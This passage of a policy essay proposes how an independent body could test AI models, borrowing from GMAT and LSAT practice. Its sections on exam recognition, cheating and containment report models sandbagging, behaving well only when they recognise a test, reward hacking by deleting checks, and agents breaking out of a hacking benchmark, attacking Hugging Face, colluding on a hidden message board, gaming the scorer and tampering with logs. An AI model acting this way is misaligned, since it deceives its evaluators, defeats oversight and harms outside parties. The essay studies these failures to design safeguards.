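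The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions matters more. Following the percentages literally would be expensive for a body that has to write new questions. If the 250 questions in each quarterly round made up a quarter of the total, the body would need another 750 for tuning, or 4,000 new questions a year rather than 1,000. It could instead do most of the tuning on retired questions, then use a few dozen new ones to check that the model hadn't just memorized the old ones.

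Developers know their models best, so they could recommend settings before the exam. OpenAI already gives evaluators such advice. The advice is probably trustworthy when the developer wants a high score, as in a coding test. But when a test measures whether the model can help build a weapon, the developer benefits from a low score, and an evaluator who relied on its advice could easily underestimate the danger. The testing body therefore needs enough skilled staff to do its own tuning, and should spend roughly the same number of hours on each model.

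The tester also has to decide beforehand how to count a refusal. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because their questions were harmless. This reduced Claude Opus 5.5's score from 67.4% to 63.0%. That rule is right for a buyer, because a refusal leaves the buyer without an answer. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a refusal should count as missing data, since the model may still be able to produce the answer.

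### Retakes, Superscores and private variants

GMAC makes candidates wait at least 16 days between exams and allows them five in any 12 months, including exams with cancelled scores. In May 2024, GMAC (2024) still listed a lifetime limit of eight, but the test-preparation firm Test Ninjas reports that GMAC dropped it that October.

Retakes need a limit because every score is partly luck. Suppose a candidate's ability doesn't change between sittings, and luck moves her score up or down along a bell curve. If she sits the exam *n* times and keeps only the best score, the luck in that score is on average

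*E*(*n*) = ∫ *x* · *n* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*n* − 1) d*x*

- *x* is the luck in one sitting, measured in standard deviations.
- φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*.
- Φ(*x*) is the chance that a sitting's luck is below *x*, so Φ(*x*)^(*n* − 1) is the chance that all the other sittings were worse.

The integral adds up every possible best score, weighted by how likely it is.

| Sittings | Average luck in the best score |
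|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

If the standard deviation were 30 points, five sittings would raise her best score by about 35 points without any improvement in her ability. Each further retake adds less, so most of the gain comes from the first few.

The Superscore that GMAC announced in June 2026 adds more luck than the best single total does, because it takes the best result in each section separately. If the three sections count equally and luck in one is unrelated to luck in the others, the gain is √3 (about 1.7) times as large. Two sittings would add about 29 points to a Superscore, compared with 17 to the best single total. Five sittings would add about 60 points, or 2 standard deviations, as much as a candidate would gain by keeping the best of 27 whole exams.

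GMAC's *What is a GMAT Superscore?* estimates that a candidate's Superscore may be 20 to 50 points higher than their score from a first or single attempt. Some of that increase would be real improvement between sittings. The Superscore has no percentile, so a school can't look up how one candidate's Superscore compares with others.

A Superscore is not necessarily a worse predictor. If every candidate sat the exam twice, everybody's score would rise by about the same amount and the order would hardly change. The unfairness comes from comparing people who had different numbers of tries. Stacy Koprince, the test-preparation teacher whom Ethier interviewed, expects more candidates to sit the exam twice but fewer to retake it many times. She was glad that schools can still rely on a single sitting, because not everyone can afford several.

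Since GMAT Superscore launched on 12 August 2026, candidates who have a Superscore can't opt out of sending it. Schools also receive the exam date for each section score, according to GMAC's *Should I wait to send my scores until after GMAT Superscore launches*. The dates help, but three sections can show at most three dates, so a school may not find out that a candidate sat the exam five times.

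AI developers have had far more tries than this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called Arena. It found that Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Developers could see the scores of all their variants and publish only the best.

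To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. They also simulated the gain from private testing, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

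Arena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary amount of variation between models. By its own analysis, a developer would gain only about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and the gain would fade as new votes came in after release. Arena also denied favouritism, saying that any developer could test as many variants as it had capacity for. It attributed the difference between the two identical copies' scores to ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlapped.

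That last point is correct, but a developer exploits noise by keeping the best of many scores. The margins for the identical copies were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high. Arena's figure of 11 points from 50 tests implies a standard deviation of about 5, which is plausible if each variant received more votes. The two sides disagree less than they appear to, and by both calculations luck adds well under 100 points.

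Selection is a bigger concern when the variants really differ, because new votes will not remove the advantage of the one that voters like best. Arena regards this selection as a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. That is true if the developer releases the variant it tested and its customers want what Arena's voters want. Neither was clearly true of the experimental Maverick. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, because several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to developers.

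Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limiting each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. LMArena's May 2025 policy does neither. It marks a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive after release, but only if more than 10 models were in private testing at once. A developer that tested 10 at once would avoid the mark and still gain about 1.5 standard deviations from luck.

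A testing body could let developers practise on retired questions as often as they liked. For the scored exam, the developer would register the snapshot beforehand, and the testing body would publish the result whatever it was. GMAC can count a candidate's attempts by scanning her palm, but a developer can slightly alter a snapshot and rename it in seconds, so any limit on attempts has to apply to the developer as a whole. If a server fails during the exam, the testing body should decide from the logs, before anyone sees the score, whether to repeat the exam.

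Repeating questions with the same snapshot is usually good practice. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and gets five tries, it will almost certainly succeed at least once, but it will succeed all five times only 59% of the time. The first result matters when a criminal can keep trying until the model succeeds, and the second matters when a hospital needs the model to be right every time.

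In Kelly and colleagues' test, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on consistency, which required a model to get all four variants of a question right on all four tries, or 16 answers in a row. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency. A buyer who saw only the single-try scores would have thought the two models fairly close. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores don't show error rates for everyday use.

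A testing body should therefore ask each question several times and publish both the average and the consistent score. The repeats require only more computing. They don't expose the question to the developer any further, because its servers received the question on the first try.

### Models that recognise the exam

A model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over. It may also do badly on purpose, which evaluators call "sandbagging", for example because it has inferred that a high score on dangerous tasks would delay its release.

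Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by letting the model learn that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. OpenAI reports that the model still answered nearly everything correctly, but in about half of these cases its reasoning showed signs that it knew its alignment was being tested. No such signs appeared in the comparison cases. The model may have answered honestly because it suspected that its honesty was being tested.

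Experiments on other recent models, such as one in which researchers edited o3's reasoning, suggest that models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. The International Network asks evaluators to report any such recognition they see, and describes measuring unspoken recognition as an open line of research.

A test that finds no misbehaviour is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. As a rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. An evaluator who saw no misbehaviour in 300 trials could conclude that the model misbehaves less than 1% of the time. But suppose the model recognised 90% of the trials as tests and always behaved well in those. Only the other 30 trials would then be evidence about ordinary use, and the true rate could be as high as 10%. The evaluator would not know which 30 they were,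 and might not know that the model had recognised any tests.

Making the exam look like ordinary work helps. A testing body could base its tasks on real requests from consenting users, keeping the usual spelling mistakes and irrelevant files, and avoid tasks with an obvious moral trap. It could also estimate how recognisable the exam is by mixing test transcripts with real ones and asking a model to tell them apart. If the model did no better than chance, the testing body could have more confidence in a clean result. Frontier models may well get better at telling the two apart, so the check would have to be repeated for each round.

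This problem is smaller for tests of ability, such as coding exams. A high score on one is still good evidence of ability, unless the model cheated.

### Cheating and containment

Models sometimes get credit for a task without doing it, which researchers call reward hacking. A model might delete a failing check or find a file of solutions left in the test environment. METR measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking. Excluding these reduced the estimate to about 6 hours.

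A testing body can't detect this kind of cheating from the total score, so somebody has to read transcripts. If a model cheats in 5% of its runs, a reader who checks 50 at random has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one case. AI models can scan the rest, though the International Network advises checking their verdicts against human judgements. The testing body should count a dishonest success as a failure and publish how many it found, because a buyer would want to know both how good a model is and whether it cheats.

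In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, cheated by breaking out and attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI and two independent firms published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026). METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

The agents seem to have been trying to improve their marks. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours they found a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days on coordinated attempts to make the scorer, the program that marked their work, accept the cheats. They also tried to tamper with the logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR reconstructed their motive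 as wanting to understand how the scorer worked, and 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

A GMAT candidate who smuggles in a phone harms the exam and perhaps other applicants, but these agents harmed a company that had nothing to do with the exam. Containing the agent is therefore part of the examiner's job, and an outside testing body can't leave it to the developer. Even when the model runs on the developer's computers, the tools it uses during the exam may run on the testing body's machines, so any escape would start there.

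Most of the precautions are ordinary computer security. The International Network recommends careful isolation and no internet access unless the task requires it. After July, a testing body should also keep the scorer on a separate machine that the agents can't reach, and block every channel between agents that are meant to work alone. It should record the agents' actions from outside their environment, in a log they can't write to. GMAC does something similar when staff send suspicious video to a regional centre for review. The testing body also needs a way to stop every agent at once, and somebody on duty with the authority to use it.

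A testing body should test its precautions before the exam. GMAC lists "secret shoppers" among its controls, presumably people who pose as candidates to see whether the staff follow the rules. A testing body could instruct a capable agent to break out of an environment that contains nothing valuable and has a second barrier around it. If the agent succeeded, the testing body would postpone the exam.

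Containment makes some of the other controls harder to maintain. An environment with no internet access is easier to recognise as a test, and it may prevent a model from doing work that depends on looking things up. One compromise is to provide a large stored copy of part of the web. This costs money and an agent might still recognise the test, but for tests of hacking it seems clearly better than a live connection. The July 2026 guidance does not cover tests of agents in detail, but UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will give them particular attention in its next round of best practices.

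### Testing a model that keeps changing

GMAC includes scores from the past five years in its reports to schools. A person's reasoning ability changes slowly enough for those scores to be useful. An AI model's score could be out of date within weeks, even if the product still had the same name.

Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select the questions for their test. By the time they tested models on the final set, Google had retired it and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results. An evaluator who hadn't noticed the change would have published the newer model's score under the older model's name.

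A testing body should attach each score to a snapshot of the model and a date, and require a new exam when the developer changes the model's weights. Changes to the tools or the safety filter may need only a partial exam. Adding a web browser, for example, could make a model much more capable, while a weaker filter would let the public use more of the abilities it already has.

Developers might not report every change, or might consider some too small to mention. The testing body could look for unreported changes by repeating its identity check every month, using the same retired questions and an ordinary account. With five developers, that would be 60 checks a year, and if the body investigated every difference larger than two standard errors, chance alone would produce about three false alarms a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a second check and a question to the developer, not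 to a public accusation.

Even a fixed snapshot needs occasional retesting, because people learn to get more out of it. Someone may write a better harness, and computing gets cheaper, so a criminal may later be able to afford a budget that only a government can afford this year. The AI Security Institute's hacking results were still improving at 100 million tokens, so they gave only a lower limit on what the models could do. For dangerous abilities, a testing body could repeat the exam every year with the best methods then available, as long as the model is in use.

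These repeat exams need not conflict with a limit on retakes. The limit exists to stop a developer from choosing its luckiest score, and here the testing body would choose the date and publish every result.

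## Holding the results and checking what developers report

A testing body can publish all its results and still lose control of how others use them. GMAC's protections cover only individual scores. In two well-known cases, a business school reported false GMAT figures for years, although nobody suggested that GMAC's own scores were wrong.

### How schools misreported sound scores

Tulane University's Freeman School of Business inflated its reported GMAT scores by an average of 35 points for five years, according to *How Tulane's B-school is moving past scandal* (Ellis, 2013). The school also claimed 116 more applicants a year than it had, which made it look more selective. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that the false figures covered the classes that entered from 2007 to 2011.

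The school discovered the problem itself in late 2012, when the new class's figures were so low that staff began to doubt the old ones. A law firm investigated and blamed a single employee. *U.S. News*, which had ranked the school 43rd, listed it as "unranked" until the school confirmed the accuracy of its next figures, so the magazine was still relying on the school's word. The following year the school ranked 67th.

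Temple University's Fox School of Business told *U.S. News* that all 255 new entrants to its online MBA had submitted GMAT scores, but only 50 had, according to Technical.ly's *Data error bumps Temple's Online MBA program from No. 1 to unranked*. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleged that the school had sent the magazine false information from at least 2014 until at least 2018. *U.S. News* ranked the online MBA first in the country every year from 2015 to 2018.

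A jury convicted the school's former dean, Moshe Porat, who had argued that the errors were innocent, and two colleagues pleaded guilty. Times Higher Education reports that enrolment in the programme doubled between 2014 and 2017, and that Temple later paid an estimated $17 million in settlements. It credits Poets&Quants with raising the first questions about the data, but Temple said its own staff had caught the error. GMAC might have caught it sooner, because if it had sent the programme fewer than 255 scores in a year, a count would have shown that the claim was false.

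A school can also mislead people without reporting anything false. Suppose that in a class of 100 students, 50 would average 700 on the GMAT, 30 would average 660, and 20 would average 600.

| What the school does | Students counted | Reported average |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and counts everyone | 100 | 668 |
| Gives the weakest 20 a test waiver | 80 | 685 |
| Also leaves out ten of the middle group, who start in January | 70 | 689 |
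| Also leaves out the other 20 in the middle group, who sent GRE scores too | 50 | 700 |

The school has raised its average by 32 points with the same 100 students and no false scores. If it also had to report that the average covered only 50 of them, readers could see how little they could infer about the whole class. GMAT scores run from 205 to 805, so the class average could be from about 453 to 753, depending on the other 50 students' scores.

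### GMAC's audits and its badge

GMAC has been trying to standardise these figures since the late 1990s. According to its *Graduate Management Education (GME) Admissions Reporting Standards* (2022), GMAC published its first reporting criteria in 2000. Nearly 200 schools adopted them, sent their data to a shared database and accepted periodic audits of whether they followed the criteria. GMAC sponsored audits until 2008 and retired the criteria in 2013. Its members endorsed a new set of standards in 2020.

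The false figures in the Tulane case began with the class of 2007, when GMAC was still sponsoring audits, so the end of the audits doesn't explain them.

The new standards would prevent some of the omissions in the example. A school that publishes figures has to count everyone who enrols between 1 October and 30 September, so its average would include the January starters. In February 2026, GMAC (2026) added standard categories for reporting test waivers.

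Enforcement is much weaker than it was under the audits. Under the 2022 standards, a school tells GMAC which of its programmes comply, and GMAC gives it a badge for its marketing. GMAC encourages the school to fill in a set of tables in case anyone questions its data, but the school doesn't have to send them to anyone. The 2026 announcement describes the badge as "verified recognition" of a school's commitment, but the only step it lists for schools with compliant programmes is to request one by email.

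The schools also write most of the rules. GMAC's *GME Admissions Reporting Standards* lists nine school representatives, including one from Tulane, and two GMAC employees on the task force that began the latest revision. Admissions staff probably know better than anyone how a class average can mislead, so it makes sense to consult them. But GMAC holds the scores, so it could also check the averages that schools report.

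### Matching student records at law schools

American law schools adopted a system of this kind in 2012. Two law schools had reported inflated figures, and some others asked the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which owns the LSAT entrance exam, to confirm theirs. In June 2012 LSAC and the American Bar Association (ABA), whose legal education section accredits law schools, announced a joint programme. According to their press release, which LSAT Blog reprinted, it was to work as follows:

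1. Every law school reports information about its first-year students to the ABA.
2. The ABA and LSAC match those students with LSAC's records.
3. They calculate the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles of the students' LSAT scores and undergraduate grades.
4. A school that asks for certification receives these figures and can publicise that they are certified.

Reporting the students was compulsory, but certification was voluntary and, in the pilot year of 2012–13, free. A certified figure is a reported statistic that the testing body has checked against its own records, which it can do without making any student's score public.

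Before the programme began, LSAC's president, Daniel Bernstine, warned that an audit would show only that the figures were "accurate for the students the school tells us are at the school" (ABA Journal, *LSAC Considers Role Confirming Law School LSAT and Grade Stats*). If a school left ten weak students off its list, LSAC would certify an average for the others. The ABA's involvement helps deter this, because a school risks more by lying to its accreditor than by lying to a magazine. Some law schools also admitted students without the LSAT, so a certified LSAT median could still leave them out.

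GMAC could do the same for business schools if an accreditor such as AACSB required lists of new students, though GMAC would probably need to change its privacy terms first. Similarly, an AI testing body has to check both whether a developer's published results are right and which results the developer left out.

### Selective reporting by AI developers

An AI developer chooses which results go into its launch announcement, much as a school chooses which students count towards its average. Developers can have a great many results to choose from. For example, METR (2026) received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks for its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1.

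Suppose a developer has scores for its own model and a rival's on 212 benchmarks, and the two models are equally good. The difference between their scores on each benchmark varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer published only its 15 best comparisons, its model would appear to lead by about 4 points on average, even though all 30 published scores were correct.

Developers can also be selective in their risk reports, which are harder to check because they depend on argument as well as scores. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated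 R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, shows how much can depend on wording. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Benzinga passed this on to investors in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration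 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended stock-market filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for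 AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models.

The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. A single estimate just below a limit is also much weaker evidence of a problem than the hundreds of Gujarat pollution readings just below the legal limit. Still, Anthropic could have avoided the question by publishing its estimate and the range around it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

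METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the investigation. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

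Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

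METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though it was very unsure. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the computer to run it.

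METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

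METR's work had other limits. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable before METR reached a conclusion. The METR employee who had discussed a job with Anthropic declined its offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the employee's work. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

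The summary of an AP story (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but left out the range from 1.3 to 3 and the restriction to well-specified tasks. A testing body could make such omissions less likely by putting a standard sentence at the top of every result with the figure, its range and what it covers.

A committee of the British House of Commons soon asked for the full report, without the redactions. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title. He asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December,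 arguing that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee.

### The right to publish and the right to redact

METR worked under several different arrangements with Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

| METR's work | Anthropic's rights over the text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of its tests of Mythos 5.1, September | To review and edit METR's draft | METR signed off the final text |
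| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, October | To veto publication and redact any part | No redactions, and minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November | To redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| Review of the August report's section on automated research, November | To redact non-public information | METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |

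Anthropic had the most power over the October review and redacted nothing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that this fairly light review drew only on the company's internal risk report. The November assessment drew on far more secret material, so there was much more to remove. Readers therefore can't judge an evaluator's freedom by the number of redactions alone.

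Even an unused veto can do harm, because an evaluator who knows that a company can block a report may soften it in advance. Nothing suggests that METR did this, but outsiders could not tell a softened draft from a frank one. A testing body should never give a developer a veto or the right to edit its conclusions.

The November terms had one feature worth copying, which was METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR has also sometimes described quite precisely what was missing. Lucas Sato of METR listed the material left out of its public report on GPT-5, including details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions. Such a list shows readers which parts of the evidence they are taking on trust, though it doesn't let them check those parts.

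### Reasons to withhold evidence

Developers and testers have good reason to keep evidence secret if it might reveal trade secrets, spoil a test, or help someone misuse a model.

The risk of **misuse** justifies withholding methods more often than results. If an evaluator finds a prompt that switches off a model's safeguards, publishing the prompt would be reckless. Publishing the failure rate, such as 30 out of 100 attempts, would do much less harm, particularly if the developer had a few weeks to fix the safeguards first.

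**Trade secrets** are harder to judge. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive. It defended the November redactions partly on safety grounds, because the information might help other developers speed up, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to "pace the frontier". The safety argument is serious, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each motive mattered. Byrne wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

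**Spoiled tests** are the easiest case, since most questions need to stay secret only until the testing body retires them.

Still, readers need enough evidence to find mistakes. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Her argument seems right for METR's assessment, where the choice of analysis alone changed the estimate from 1.1 to 2.9. It applies less to a coding test with agreed rules, whose score a buyer can use without reading every transcript.

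A developer may also allow a report only if some of it stays secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if the report was otherwise impossible, and suggested that Congress seek the full version. A legal right of access would weaken the argument for accepting redactions, because the developer could no longer prevent the report by refusing to take part.

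A testing body could make it a rule to publish all its conclusions and scores. A developer could ask it to redact supporting evidence, giving a reason for each passage, and an independent panel would settle disagreements within ten working days. Regulators and the relevant parliamentary committees would still receive the full text in confidence. Redactions for commercial reasons would expire after a year unless the panel renewed them. AI methods become outdated quickly, so most of these secrets would probably have little commercial value by then.

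The panel could also publish a range instead of an exact number. If a developer's secret estimate was 1.97, "between 1.5 and 2.5" would protect the precise figure. But if a safety rule applied at 2, that range would hide whether the developer had met the rule. Readers would need that fact most, so the testing body would have to publish it too.

### A public register of tests

GMAC can't publish applicants' scores because applicants are entitled to privacy. AI models have no such right, so a testing body could publish every model's results in a public register, and buyers would no longer have to rely on the developer's summary.

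Each entry in the register should follow the same template:

- the date on which someone registered the test, and the date it finished;
- the hash of the snapshot, and the names of the products that use it;
- who ran the test, who chose them, who paid, and any conflicts of interest, for which AEF-1's checklist would be a start;
- the number of questions and the hash of the question file;
- the harness, tools, computing budget and number of tries;
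- all other attempts by the same developer, including those with private variants;
- the score, its margin of error, and how many answers were refusals or cheating;
- each redaction, the reason for it, and whether any conclusion depends on it;
- later corrections, with the original figure still visible.

No field in the register should be blank. GMAC's reporting tables let a school answer "Data Not Collected" or "Choose Not to Report", which at least tells readers whether the school has the figure. The register could use "not tested", "access refused", "abandoned" and "result withheld". The check of Anthropic's computing would be listed as "abandoned", with a note that Anthropic dropped it. Buyers shouldn't replace a withheld result with an average score, which is what *Fortune* does for schools.

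The register couldn't include every test a developer runs, because developers test their models constantly while building them. It should cover all outside tests, and any internal test that the developer wants to quote in public or use to justify a release. A developer could still run a hundred tests privately and register only the five that went well. Requiring developers to register each test before running it and to publish the result whatever it is, as proposed earlier for scored exams, would close this loophole.

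Someone also has to watch the testing body. It could deposit a copy of its records with a second organisation, such as a national library, and publish a hash of the register each week, so that it couldn't quietly change an old score.

### Certifying one score

Suppose a developer wants to announce that its new model, Heron, solves 83% of the 500 tasks in a public coding test. The developer registered the test in advance and ran it five times on its own computers, using the testing body's software, which sent a log of every run directly to the testing body. The testing body has its own records to check the claim against, as LSAC did.

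1. **Fix the claim.** The developer states exactly what the 83% means. It comes from the best of the five runs, in which Heron solved 365 tasks out of the 440 that the developer counted.
2. **Find what is missing.** The developer left out 60 tasks. The logs show that the server failed on 20 of them before Heron could start. On the other 40, Heron refused or ran out of time, so they count as failures.
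3. **Look for cheating.** A scan of the transcripts, which human reviewers confirm, finds that Heron copied 12 of its 365 solutions from a file it should not have been able to read.
4. **Include every run.** The testing body corrects the other four runs in the same way and averages all five.

| Stage | Tasks solved | Tasks counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's claim | 365 | 440 | 83% |
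| After restoring refusals and timeouts | 365 | 480 | 76% |
| After removing cheating | 353 | 480 | 74% |
| Average of all five runs | – | 480 | 72% |

5. **Test the public product.** After release, the testing body gives Heron 100 of the tasks, chosen at random, through an ordinary account. Heron solves 70. With a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, this is consistent with 72% but not with 83%.
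6. **Hear the developer.** The developer has seven days to object, the same time that GMAC gives a candidate to appeal. It might show, for instance, that some of the timeouts were really server failures.
7. **Publish the certified figure.** The register records that this snapshot of Heron solved 72% of 480 public coding tasks, give or take 4 points, averaged over five runs. It also gives the tools and budget, explains the 20 missing tasks, and notes that the developer had originally claimed 83%.

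Most of this work needs no secret information and little judgement, so it should be quick and cheap. Step 2 is the hardest part, because the developer may have good reasons for leaving some tasks out. The testing body needs to settle its rules on omissions beforehand.

The certificate should warn of possible contamination if the tasks were already public when the developer trained Heron. The developer could quote the 72% in its advertising, but only with the margin of error and a link to the full entry. The entry would stay in the register even if the developer withdrew its request after seeing the corrected figure.
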